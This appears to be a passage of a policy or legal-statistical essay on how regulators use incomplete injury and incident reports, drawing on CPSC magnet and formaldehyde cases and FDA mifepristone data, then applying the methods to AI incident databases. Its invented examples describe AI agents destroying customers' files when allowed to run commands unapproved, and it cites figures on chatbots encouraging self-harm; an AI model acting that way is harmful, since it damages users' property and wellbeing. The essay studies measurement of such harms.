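Judge Bacharach dissented. He thought a reasonable person could accept the CPSC's evidence, and that the law required nothing more. Besides the hospital records, he cited a survey of doctors, testimony about a published study, and medical experts who called the statistics a serious underestimate. The study found more than 16,000 emergency visits for swallowed magnets over ten years, with a rise beginning in 2009, when the sets became popular.

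Bacharach would not have considered the timing of the data, because nobody had raised it during the comment period. The majority answered that the problem was obvious from the agency's own figures. He replied that the CPSC's choice was not obviously wrong, because data from before mid-2012 showed how many children got hurt when companies could sell the magnets freely.

Bacharach's argument about timing has some force. To estimate what a rule would achieve, an agency has to imagine the market without it, and the market of 2013 existed only because the agency had intervened. However, a market without the new rule would still have had the toy standard, and the CPSC had not estimated how many injuries would remain if it enforced that standard properly. His other evidence helps the agency less, because it shows that injuries increased when the magnets arrived but not by how much, and the agency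 needed a number to weigh against the cost of the rule.

### What the agency changed

Six years later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued a new rule, *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022), which sorts every case by what the report reveals about the product. The table gives the results for 2010 to 2021.

| Product involved | Cases in the hospital sample | National estimate | Direct reports |
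|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule: magnet sets, magnetic desk toys and similar items, jewellery | 245 | 5,000 | 286 |
| Unidentified | 874 | 20,000 | 76 |
| Not covered: children's toys, science kits, home and kitchen magnets | 65 | 1,600 | 33 |
| Total | 1,184 | 26,600 | 395 |

Nearly three-quarters of the hospital cases were still unidentified, so a rule that relied on those cases as the 2014 rule had might well have failed too.

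This time the CPSC's main estimate counted only cases linked to covered products. The agency estimated 743 such injuries a year from 2017 to 2021. About 481 of the patients went to emergency rooms, and the rest went to a doctor or clinic or straight into hospital. The agency valued the medical bills, lost work and suffering at $51.8 million a year.

The CPSC moved the unidentified cases to a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether a conclusion changes under different assumptions. It calculated the results if the rule addressed 25%, 50% or all of these cases' costs. At 100%, the cases would add $167.9 million a year, for a total of $219.7 million. The agency presented this total as a theoretical upper limit, so the case for the rule did not depend on it. These figures follow the Tenth Circuit's reading of the $167.9 million as an addition, but in other passages the agency gives that amount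 as the total for all cases.

The CPSC did not know how many magnets companies sold or how much buyers valued them. It asked for this information and received none, so it estimated the rule's cost by assuming annual sales of 100,000 to one million products and a loss to buyers and sellers of $20 to $35 on each. This gave a cost of between $2 million and $35 million a year. Even the highest cost was well below the $51.8 million benefit, so in 2022 the agency did not need to know the exact figure. In 2014, the answer had depended on where in the range the true figure lay.

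The new rule also covered more products, which made identification easier. In 2014 the CPSC had to show that a child had swallowed part of a magnet set, but in 2022 a hospital note about a magnetic bracelet or an adult's desk toy was enough, because the rule covered those too. The agency admitted that it might have put some magnets in the wrong category, such as recording part of a magnet set as jewellery, but this probably made no difference, since the rule covered both. The court had found a third fault in 2016, the neglect of teachers and researchers who used the magnets, so the CPSC exempted products sold solely to such users for their work.

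### Evidence about the unidentified cases

The CPSC still had to explain why it included the unidentified cases in its analysis. Among cases where it could identify the product, 245 of 310 (79%) in the hospital sample involved covered products, as did 90% in the direct reports. The agency reasoned that the unidentified cases were probably similar. This is plausible but not certain, since people may be more likely to name an unusual product than a fridge magnet.

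Injury trends also suggested that most of the unidentified cases involved magnet sets. Excluding cases that involved products known to be outside the rule, hospitals treated an estimated 2,300 cases a year from 2010 to 2013, 1,300 a year from 2014 to 2016, and 2,400 a year from 2017 to 2021. The 2014 rule applied only to magnet sets, and the court struck it down in November 2016. If most of the unidentified cases had involved other magnets, the total should not have fallen so far while that rule was in place and risen again afterward.

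The agency's chair drew a stronger conclusion in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn Saric*, writing that the figures removed "any doubt" that a safety rule was uniquely effective. The figures leave some doubt. The 2014 rule took effect only in April 2015, and the CPSC counted 2014 with the years of the rule because companies were probably preparing for it. Estimated cases had already fallen from 2,700 in 2012 to 2,000 in 2013, after the agency's enforcement campaign. The rise from 1,400 in 2016 to 2,900 in 2017 is better evidence because it came so soon after the court's decision.

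Trade groups made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that the CPSC had mistaken correlation for cause. The Tenth Circuit answered that the agency had used the trend only to interpret cases left out of its primary estimate, so the trend was not the main basis for the rule. The groups also said children were swallowing more small objects of every kind, but their own graph showed the increase for magnets had started earlier. They blamed weaker enforcement too, although the agency had carried out 20 recalls covering more than 13.8 million units between 2010 and 2022.

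### How imperfect the data could be

The data still had serious gaps. A single swallowed magnet is usually much less dangerous than two, but the CPSC had not separated the cases, and it did not know how strong the magnets were. The court accepted the agency's explanation that hospital notes lack such detail, then considered whether the gaps could change the result. Patients admitted to hospital accounted for $41.7 million of the $51.8 million. Children who swallow one weak magnet rarely need admission, so excluding them would probably not reduce the total by much.

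The Consumer Product Safety Commission warned that its estimate of 161 patients a year admitted through emergency rooms might be unreliable because it came from a small number of cases. The opinion does not mention this weakness, although those patients account for $28.1 million, more than half of the main estimate. A future challenger might emphasize it more.

The Tenth Circuit upheld the rule because the agency had acknowledged these uncertainties, used ranges where it lacked exact figures, and found that the benefits exceeded the costs in every scenario. The judges relied partly on *Prometheus Radio*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision about rules made with limited data. An agency that followed the same method for AI could therefore use many doubtful reports, as long as its conclusion did not depend on them.

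### Sorting 200 reports about an AI agent

Suppose an agency wants to restrict version 3 of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, when customers let it run commands on their computers without approving each one. After removing duplicates and reports it could not confirm, the agency has 200 reports from one year in which an AI agent apparently destroyed a customer's files. The numbers in this example are invented.

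To tie a report to a regulated product, the agency needs to know which model and version was running and how the customer had deployed it, including what the agent had permission to do. A report that says only "An AI agent deleted my files" omits these details, just as "child swallowed magnet" omits which magnet product was involved.

| What the report establishes | Reports | How the agency uses it |
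|---|---|---|
| The right model, version and deployment | 24 | Main count |
| The right model and version, but not the deployment | 30 | Upper bound only |
| The right model, but not the version | 56 | Upper bound only |
| An AI agent, but not which model | 62 | Upper bound only |
| A different model, version or deployment | 28 | Excluded |

The main count is 24 and the upper bound is 172. The upper bound applies only to the reports that the agency holds, since it cannot include unreported incidents. The agency also cannot scale up the 24 to a national figure as the CPSC did, because the reports do not come from a probability sample.

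Suppose also that each incident costs $50,000 and that the rule would prevent all of them at a cost of $2 million a year. The benefits are then $1.2 million under the main count and $8.6 million under the upper bound. The agency is in the same position as the CPSC when it lost in 2016, because the rule's benefits cover its cost only if some of the doubtful reports are genuine. But the agency now knows that it needs 40 incidents to cover the cost, so investigators have to confirm 16 of the 148 doubtful reports. If the rule cost only $1 million a year, the 24 confirmed incidents would be enough, and the agency could leave the doubtful reports in a sensitivity analysis.

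The agency could also use the reports it has classified to estimate how many of the others involved the regulated product. Of the 52 reports it could classify, 24 involved the product, or 46%. Applying that share to the other 148 would add about 68, for a total of 92. But customers who know which version they were running are probably more technical than most and may be more willing to give an agent wide permissions, so the 46% could be too high. The estimate belongs in the sensitivity analysis, with a statement that it assumes the same share in both groups.

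### Logs and confirmation from the provider

The evidence an agency needs depends on what is missing from the report. For the 30 reports with an unknown deployment, it needs the customer's settings or a session log showing which permissions the agent had and which commands it ran. For the 56 with an unknown version, it needs the model identifier that the service recorded with each request. The date may be enough if the provider was running only one version at the time, but providers often run several. A product name is even weaker evidence, because one chatbot or coding tool may pass requests to different models. For the 62 reports with no model named, the agency could at least identify the provider from a bill or account record.

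New evidence can also move a report out of the main count. Investigators might learn from a log that an employee deleted the files, or that the customer had switched to another model the week before. The agency should write down its sorting rules before it looks at the new evidence, and apply them whether they add a report to the count or remove one. Otherwise a company could argue that investigators had checked only the reports they hoped to add.

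The provider can often confirm fastest whether its product was involved. Investigators could send it the times of the incidents and the customers' account identifiers, and ask which model and version handled the requests. An admission is strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest. A denial deserves less weight unless the provider supplies the logs, and a report should stay in the doubtful group if the provider says only that it found no record. The agency should ask early because companies keep logs for a limited time.

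In 2012 the CPSC could require magnet companies to hand over information about possible hazards because the Consumer Product Safety Act already required them to report it. An AI regulator without such a power would depend on customers who had kept their own records and on providers willing to help. The regulator should record any refusal, which would at least help explain to a court why the data are incomplete.

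A broader rule would reduce the work of identifying the product in each report, as it did for magnets. Suppose the agency regulates any AI agent that can delete files without approval, and 70 of the other 176 reports describe such an agent. The main count rises from 24 to 94, because the model and version no longer matter. But the rule now imposes costs on many more companies, including some whose products appear in none of the reports. The agency would have to count those costs and explain why the danger comes from the permission to delete files and not from a defect in one model.

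### When an update or a pause changes the trend

Suppose that 180 of the 200 reports date from the first half of the year and 20 from the second half, after the provider released version 3.1. The provider says that it has fixed the problem and that the rule is unnecessary. If the agency based its estimate on the first six months and justified that choice only by saying that those months represent the market without intervention, it would repeat the CPSC's 2014 mistake.

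It first has to find out why the reports fell. The newest months of any dataset tend to show fewer incidents because some reports have yet to arrive. Customers might also have stopped using the agent after the bad publicity, or stopped bothering to report a familiar fault. If reports about competing agents fell just as much, the update is probably not the main reason.

Unlike a repair, a pause in deployment leaves an agent as dangerous as before, and incidents stop only because nobody is using it. The agency can reasonably use data from before the pause if it explains this and shows that the provider is free to resume service. If the agency asked for the pause, it has a particular duty to address the pause's effect in its analysis, because the court in the 2016 decision faulted the CPSC for ignoring a change that its own enforcement had caused.

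An update changes the product, so older reports may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. The agency could test both versions on the tasks that led to lost files. It should also check whether customers can still choose version 3, and whether the 20 later reports came from customers who did. Providers sometimes release an update in stages, which lets the agency compare customers who have it with those still waiting, as long as both groups use the agent for similar work.

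A successful repair does not prove that a rule is unnecessary. The provider could reverse the update, the next version could bring the fault back, and other companies might never have fixed it. These arguments resemble the CPSC's case against relying on recalls, and the agency should present them beside the injury figures, not in a separate discussion of alternatives. It should also calculate the benefits at the lower, more recent rate. If the rule is still worth its cost at that rate, the dispute about the trend matters much less; otherwise, the agency needs evidence that the incidents are likely to return.

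## Correcting for who reports and who does not

Even after tracing every report to the right product, an agency knows only about the events that somebody chose to report. Some people and companies are much more likely to report than others, and these differences can change from year to year. Before the agency can conclude anything from the number of reports, it has to work out how the reported events differ from all the events that occurred.

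### How reports misrepresent events

The most familiar problem is under-reporting. The Fifth Circuit (2023) cited an example in a dispute over the abortion drug mifepristone. A doctor testifying for the plaintiffs had obtained figures from one provider, Planned Parenthood, which reported 1,530 adverse events for 2010. FAERS, the FDA's database, had only 664 for all providers in the country. Even if all 664 had come from Planned Parenthood, the database would have captured only 43% of that provider's events. This comparison assumes both counts covered the same kinds of event, which the court did not examine. Other testimony suggested why doctors do not report. Many probably did not know they should, and one had spent two hours getting the FDA's website to accept a form.

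The gap can be far wider for AI, especially when nobody is visibly injured. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users raised the subject. It combines OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent with estimates of the number of US chatbot users and of how often ChatGPT gave an undesirable answer. The result is about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, six of which described individual people. The estimate treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, and an undesirable answer is not an injury. But even if the 2025 estimate were 100 times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations,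 compared with those six cases.

Publicity and duplicates can together inflate a count. For the same question, the OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, as the press covered suicides and the lawsuits that followed. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the danger, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries rose almost tenfold, while the researchers' estimate of harmful conversations rose by only about 70%. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 77 entries clearly did not represent new victims.

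Press attention can also fade. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, so a database could miss a growing share of them. The paper judges, without measuring, that this effect outweighs the extra reporting that comes with public interest in AI.

Famous companies appear often in the databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla had deployed the system in 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database and Facebook in 36, each about 6% of the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. It warns that press-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. These companies also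 have many users, so their high counts partly reflect how much people use their products. An agency could separate the effect of press coverage from that of heavy use by comparing each company's share of press-based entries with its share in a source that does not depend on journalists, such as the crash reports that car makers must file.

According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from English-language media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on three databases for 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same bias towards English. The researchers did not record each incident's country, so they cannot say how large the bias is. None of the accounts comes from a child, and the researchers also expect their data to under-count slow harms,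 such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single event that someone could report.

A company that looks harder for failures will find more of them. A language model counted the harmful conversations in matching entries of the AI Incident Database, and its count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one of which relied on OpenAI's own statement about users with suicidal thoughts. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. A regulator who ranked companies by such counts would penalise OpenAI for measuring the problem and publishing the result. It would be fairer to have every company search a random sample of its conversations using the same method.

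Some of these errors matter less when an agency compares two periods. If a database always captures 2% of incidents, twice as many entries still means twice as many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare trends, but the method works only if the share captured stays the same, and a well-publicised lawsuit between the two periods could easily change that share.

### Formaldehyde in 1,164 homes

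In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Chief Judge Clark (1983) discussed a sample of complainants when explaining why the Fifth Circuit was striking down a ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. Installers mixed this foam on site and pumped it into the walls of houses, where it hardened and gave off formaldehyde gas. In April 1982, after a six-year investigation, the CPSC banned the foam in homes and schools because it believed that the gas irritated people's eyes, noses and throats, and because a laboratory study had found nasal cancer in rats that breathed high doses of it.

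To estimate the cancer risk, the CPSC collected formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 homes insulated with the foam and calculated an average of 0.08 parts per million (ppm) over the nine years after installation. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03 ppm. The agency then put the measurements from the insulated homes and the results of the rat study into a computer model, which predicted that someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years would have an additional cancer risk of up to 51 in a million.

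But the occupants of 827 of the 1,164 homes (71%) had complained about the foam, and people are more likely to complain if their house has a high level of formaldehyde. The manufacturers blamed many of the high readings on faulty installation, such as foam in attics or interior walls. State agencies had taken most of the measurements, and their methods differed. The CPSC did not explain why it relied so heavily on homes with complaints, or why it had not tested a random sample of homes before banning the product.

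The agency also had laboratory tests of foam panels, which it considered valid because the results were similar to those from the homes. The panels averaged 0.13 ppm, but there were only nine of them, and seven averaged 0.07 ppm. They had spent nine to twelve months under black plastic sheeting in an open carport. The court held that the similar results "validate neither" study.

The court accepted that the measurements suggested the foam "appreciably raises" formaldehyde levels. But it rejected them as a basis for calculating the risk in an average home, because the sample did not consist of average homes. It also objected that the other half of the calculation relied on a single rat study.

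A Canadian study that the manufacturers cited suggests how much the selection could matter. Formaldehyde averaged 0.054 ppm in 1,146 insulated homes that had been the subject of enquiries, 0.040 ppm in 651 insulated homes chosen at random, and 0.034 ppm in 378 homes without the foam. The foam therefore seemed to add 0.020 ppm in the homes with enquiries, more than three times the 0.006 ppm it seemed to add in the random sample. The CPSC objected that the study did not account for the age of the foam, which gives off less gas over time. If the homes with enquiries had newer foam, that could explain part of the difference.

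The CPSC asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly demanded precise estimates of cancer and wrongly rejected its exposure data. The decision stood, and the Tenth Circuit relied on it in the first magnet case. The CPSC's complaint has some merit, because the court never asked how much the bias could have changed the result. In the model, risk was proportional to dose at low levels, so if the foam added only a third as much formaldehyde, the upper estimate would fall to about 17 in a million. If the CPSC had shown that the ban was worthwhile even at that figure, as it later did for magnets, the court might have upheld the ban despite the sampling problem. The Fifth Circuit also applied the stricter reading of the substantial-evidence test that the Tenth Circuit has since rejected.

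### Showing that a hazard exists and measuring it

The CPSC's evidence of irritation came mainly from complaints. From 1979 to 1981 it investigated 350 homes whose occupants reported symptoms, and recorded the type of foam, how it was installed, the surroundings and each person's symptoms. Many families had moved out, and several people had needed hospital treatment.

The manufacturers called these complaints worthless because the symptoms resembled colds and flu, doctors had linked very few of them to formaldehyde, and investigators had measured the gas in very few of the homes. The CPSC replied that in many homes more than one person had fallen ill. It also said that symptoms normally started immediately after installation, often lasted for months or years, and frequently cleared up when people left the house, and that doctors had confirmed the connection in several cases.

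This persuaded the court that the foam was "not completely innocent", and it agreed with the CPSC that the complaints, taken together, "do identify a real problem". But the complaints did not show how likely anyone was to fall ill, and without that the court could not weigh the harm against the cost of a ban. Another 350 complaints would not have helped, because they too would have given no information about homes whose occupants had not complained.

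The CPSC tried to get the missing likelihood from a report by the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had concluded that somewhat less than 20% of people might react to formaldehyde at 0.25 ppm. Clark called this finding "worth exactly nothing" for the court's purposes because it didn't include how severe the reactions would be, "somewhat less than 20%" was too vague to review, and 0.25 ppm was far above the usual level in insulated homes. The objection about the level is weaker than it sounds, because Clark had earlier described the experts' conclusion as applying to concentrations below 0.25 ppm, which would include those in the homes.

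The court did not need to decide any of this, because the CPSC's lawyer had conceded that the ban required both findings and the cancer finding had already failed. A later court might therefore give the discussion less weight. Regulators can still use it, because the court asked for a prediction of likelihood only "in general terms". A rough estimate from a fair sample would probably have served the CPSC better than a precise one from homes that had drawn complaints.

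A regulator with 350 well-investigated reports of an AI agent deleting files could likewise establish that the agent sometimes does this and learn a good deal about how. To find out how common the deletions are, the regulator would have to draw a random sample of the agent's sessions from the provider's logs, including sessions nobody reported, and check each one for lost files. The reports would still help it decide what to look for, and they could justify a public warning or a demand for the logs. They might even be enough under a statute that requires only that a covered incident has occurred, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act appears to.

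### Treating silence as safety

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of reports as evidence that a product is safe. The Fifth Circuit accused the FDA of this in its mifepristone decision, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. FDA*. According to Judge Elrod (2023), when the FDA approved the drug in 2000, it required prescribers to report any hospitalisation, blood transfusion or other serious event to the company behind the drug. In 2016 it dropped this duty for non-fatal events, because 15 years of reports had left its view of the drug's risks essentially unchanged. At the same time, it allowed women to take the drug up to 70 days into pregnancy instead of 49, and allowed health workers other than doctors to prescribe it.

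In 2021 the FDA decided to stop enforcing a rule that patients must obtain mifepristone in person. It relied partly on its adverse event database, FAERS, which had only five adverse events for a period when the rule was not in force. The FDA found no apparent difference between that period and periods when the rule was in force. The Fifth Circuit held that the doctors and medical groups challenging the FDA would probably win on this point. It reasoned that the FDA had given up prescribers, perhaps its best source of data, and that it was unreasonable to "use the resulting absence of data to support its decision". The FDA itself had warned in its description of FAERS that nobody could use the database to calculate how often an event occurs.

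The FDA replied that it had also considered data from the manufacturer, Danco, but Danco's cases were already in FAERS. The published studies did not make up for this either, since the FDA had described them only as "not inconsistent" with its conclusion. The court also criticised the 2016 decision to end the reporting duty, because the reassuring 15-year record came from a time of stricter conditions and the FDA had not considered whether loosening them might change the risk.

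PhRMA (2024), the drug industry's main trade group, told the Supreme Court that the Fifth Circuit had "fundamentally misunderstood" adverse-event reporting. The opinion does describe FAERS as entirely voluntary, although the judges acknowledged that Danco still had to report serious events. The FDA could also have argued that its comparison had some value if reporting was equally incomplete with and without in-person dispensing. But five events could reveal only a large change, and a patient who receives pills by post may be less likely to tell the prescriber about a complication.

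The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2024 because the challengers lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that would let them sue. It did not decide whether the FDA had used its data properly. The Fifth Circuit's criticism therefore does not bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

The dispute has continued in a case brought by Louisiana. Sneed (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks FDA rule that allows women to obtain abortion drugs by mail* that the Fifth Circuit had temporarily restored the in-person requirement across the country on 1 May. The Supreme Court then blocked any change while the case continues. CBS News reported in *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year angers abortion rights opponents* that by October a Fifth Circuit panel had questioned whether Louisiana had standing either. Meanwhile, the FDA is studying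 the drug's safety with data from large health networks and insurers, and expects to report by March 2027. These data probably depend less than FAERS does on doctors having time to file reports.

An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer reported no critical incidents under a law like California's. The developer might have had none, or it might not have looked. Suppose that each incident has a probability *p* of producing a report, regardless of what happens with the others. The probability that *n* incidents produce no reports at all is then:

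(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each incident has a 5% chance of being reported, there is a 36% chance that 20 incidents will produce no reports, and it takes 59 incidents to bring that chance below 5%. If each has a 50% chance of being reported, five incidents are enough. An agency that wants to treat a lack of reports as evidence of few incidents therefore needs a rough estimate of the reporting rate. It could audit a random sample of the developer's logs and check what share of the incidents it finds the developer had reported.

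### Estimating the missing incidents from two databases

When two collections overlap, an agency can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed. This technique, called capture-recapture, is common in biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the basic version, in which researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The share of the second group with tags should be about the same as the share of the whole population that the researchers caught the first time. In symbols:

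*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *n*₁₂

Here *N* is the size of the whole population, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and *n*₁₂ is the number of animals in both.

Suppose that database A lists 120 incidents in which AI agents destroyed customers' files, database B lists 80, and 40 appear in both. (These numbers are invented.) Database A has half of B's incidents, so it probably has about half of all incidents, and the total is probably about 240. The two databases contain 160 different incidents between them, so about 80 are missing from both. The standard formula for sampling error gives a range of roughly 197 to 283 for the total.

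The calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to enter a database, and that its presence in one database does not affect its chance of being in the other. This is rarely true of AI databases that rely on the press. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, of which newspapers covered 240, and that both databases draw only on newspapers. If A picks up half of the covered incidents and B independently picks up a third, they will have 120 and 80 entries with 40 in common, as before. The estimate of 240 is then the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The other 760 had no chance of entering either database, and the range of 197 to 283 does not account for them.

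Other problems change the overlap itself. The table keeps the databases at 120 and 80 incidents and shows how much the estimate can vary.

| Situation | Incidents in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 40 | 240 |
| Both databases favour famous companies | 60 | 160 |
| Database B copies all its incidents from A | 80 | 120 |
| The databases mostly cover different languages | 10 | 960 |
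| The agency overlooks 10 matches because the titles differ | 30 | 320 |

Copying between databases can make the estimate too low. An agency that compared the AI Incident Database with MIT's tracker, which reuses the database's incidents, would wrongly conclude that the database had missed nothing. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 10 incidents in common it is 960, but one more match would reduce it to 873.

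The agency cannot tell which of these situations applies from two databases, because they give it only one overlap to study. With a third source, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between the other two. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022), whose cases include Gulf War survivors, uses a model that allows for dependence between lists and for some people being easier to find than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems in a related way to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents. These models still need assumptions about the events that nobody recorded.

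For AI incidents, an agency would do better to compare a press-based database with records collected in a different way, such as a provider's support tickets or insurance claims. Serious incidents would probably still be more likely to appear in both, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of total incidents too low. If the agency had matched the records carefully, it could present the result as a probable minimum. That might be enough for an agency with 24 confirmed incidents and a rule that needs 40 to cover its cost. The agency would have to put both sets of records and its matching rules in the administrative record, so that the company could check whether the 16 missing incidents were likely to be real.

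## Turning counts into rates

To judge how dangerous a product is, an agency needs a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by a measure of exposure, such as runs, users or miles. Even a complete count is not enough by itself. If an AI agent destroyed customers' files 240 times in a year, that would be alarming in 10,000 runs and much less so in 10 billion.

Three quantities determine how many reports an agency receives:

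reported events = exposure × event rate × probability of being reported

A rise in any of the three produces more reports. In this invented example, reports about an AI agent double while the agent becomes safer.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Total incidents | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
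| Chance that someone reports an incident | 10% | 16% | × 1.6 |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | × 2 |

An agency that sees only the last row might conclude that the agent has become twice as dangerous. If it also knows the number of sessions, it can calculate that reports fell from 2 to 1.6 per million sessions. This drop of a fifth understates the true drop of half, because dividing by sessions corrects for increased use but not for people's greater willingness to report.

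The total number of incidents also matters. The second year had 50 more incidents than the first, so a rule that prevented every incident would do more good in the second year, even though the average session was safer. An agency needs the total to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, and the rate to judge whether an update worked or whether one product is worse than another.

### Sampling hospitals with known weights

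NEISS, the CPSC's hospital system, takes its cases from emergency-room records, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Griffin (2026) explains in *Modernization or Misstep?* that a coordinator at each participating hospital reads the day's records, picks out those that qualify and gives each a product code. Walk-behind and riding mowers, for example, have different codes.

*Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026), a CPSC staff report on electric bicycles and scooters, gives a recent example. The sample hospitals treated 1,273 e-bike injuries in 2024. Each case represents about 47 injuries on average, which gives a national estimate of 59,200. The coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) was 0.15, so the standard error was about 8,900 and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42,000 to 77,000.

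The CPSC treats an estimate as reportable only if it is at least 1,200 injuries, is based on at least 20 cases and has a coefficient of variation below 0.33. An estimate can fail even with many cases. The 2020 estimate for e-scooters failed with 652 cases, while the 2024 estimate for self-balancing scooters had a coefficient of only 0.12 with 324 cases. E-scooter injuries were probably concentrated in a few cities, so the estimate depended heavily on which hospitals were in the sample.

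NEISS still has no measure of exposure, such as miles ridden. Estimated e-bike injuries rose from an average of 6,300 a year in 2017–2021 to 59,200 in 2024, and Tark links the increase to the growing popularity of e-bikes. That is very likely right, but nobody can tell from the hospital data whether e-bikes became more or less dangerous per mile. Some of the latest increase may also come from better identification, because e-bikes got their own product code in 2024 and a follow-up survey that year moved 53 cases from ordinary bicycles to e-bikes.

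NEISS is in a less certain state than when the magnet cases were decided. In 2025 the Tenth Circuit noted that the trade groups challenging the magnet rule did not dispute that NEISS was reliable for national estimates. A month later, Carrier Management (2025) reported that the part of NEISS covering all injuries was ending because of firings at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had supported it. NEISS continued to collect data on consumer products. Consumer Federation of America's *Ending Injury Data Collection Jeopardizes Consumer Safety* (2025) put the sample at about 100 emergency departments at the time, but in July 2026 the CPSC (2026) described a sample of roughly 70, out of more than 5,000 in the country, with none in 14 states.

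The agency has also lost staff. Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions* lists about 545 staff in fiscal year 2024 and 459 in the 2026 budget request. Griffin adds that the president fired three commissioners and that one in five career employees left in the first 16 months of his second term.

Seventy hospitals chosen at random can give an unbiased national estimate, even if some states have no hospital in the sample, though the margin of error will be wider than with a larger sample. Departures can bias the estimate if hospitals leave for reasons connected with the injuries they treat. If overstretched city hospitals drop out first, for example, the remaining hospitals will under-represent city injuries unless statisticians can adjust the weights.

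The CPSC plans to replace the system by early 2027 with one called NEISS-R, which would take electronic health records through a contractor. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* reports that the number of records would grow from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million, from 100 hospitals across all 50 states. The present method produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

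The launch went badly. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026), in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*, reported that the contractor had told hospitals they had to take part and that the CPSC wanted the contractor to receive patients' names and addresses. The American Hospital Association, in *Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities FY 2027 and/or 2028* (2026), asked the agency to keep participation voluntary and hold a notice-and-comment period. The acting chairman then told Nextgov/FCW that the programme had always been voluntary, but he did not commit to a comment period. In a September letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) called on the CPSC to suspend the project.

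Most of this dispute is about privacy, but part of it affects the statistics. The CPSC says it will work only with hospitals connected to a particular federal data network, and a small number of hospitals have declined to join. A hospital outside the network has no chance of selection, so even with five times as many records, no weighting can make the sample represent it unless similar hospitals are in the network. Switching from human coders to software could also create a false trend if the software finds injuries that the coders used to miss. The CPSC could measure this effect by running both methods at the same hospitals for some months. When it revised the sample in 2024, it adjusted for the break in the data by applying new weights to older records.

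A regulator that samples an AI agent's sessions could weight them as NEISS weights its cases. In an invented example, a provider's agent runs 10 million sessions in a year and can delete files without approval in 1 million of them. Investigators examine one in 50 of those 1 million sessions and find 12 cases of lost files, which represent 600. They examine one in 1,000 of the other 9 million and find one case, which represents 1,000. The estimated total is 1,600 cases, of which 1,000 come from a single examined session.

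The estimate's coefficient of variation is about 0.63, so it would fail the CPSC's test. If the investigators examined one in 100 of the 9 million sessions and found ten cases, the estimated total would still be 1,600, but the coefficient would fall to about 0.23. They would have to read 90,000 of those sessions instead of 9,000, which is probably feasible only if software does the first screening.

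### Comparing shares within a reporting system

An agency without a sample can compare reports with each other. Drug regulators do this to decide which suspected reactions to investigate. They check whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. The comparison needs four counts, shown here with invented figures for an AI agent.

| | Reports of lost files | All other reports |
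|---|---|---|
| Agent X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 |
| All other agents | *c* = 50 | *d* = 950 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

[*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

The reporting odds ratio uses odds in place of shares:

(*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*) = (30 ÷ 170) ÷ (50 ÷ 950) ≈ 3.4

Neither formula contains a measure of use. If twice as many people use Agent X, or if its users become twice as likely to report every kind of failure, *a* and *b* both double and the ratios stay the same. This makes the method attractive for AI incidents, because usage figures for AI systems are mostly secret.

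Because of the same cancellation, the proportional ratio does not show when a product is dangerous in every way. If Agent X started failing ten times as often in every category, its ratio would still be 3. The ratio can also change when the hazard has not. Suppose the provider fixes other faults, and *b* falls from 170 to 70. Lost files now make up 30% of the reports about Agent X, and the ratio doubles to 6, although the agent destroys as many files as before. Similarly, if a lawsuit about lost files doubled *a*, the ratio would rise from 3 to about 5.2.

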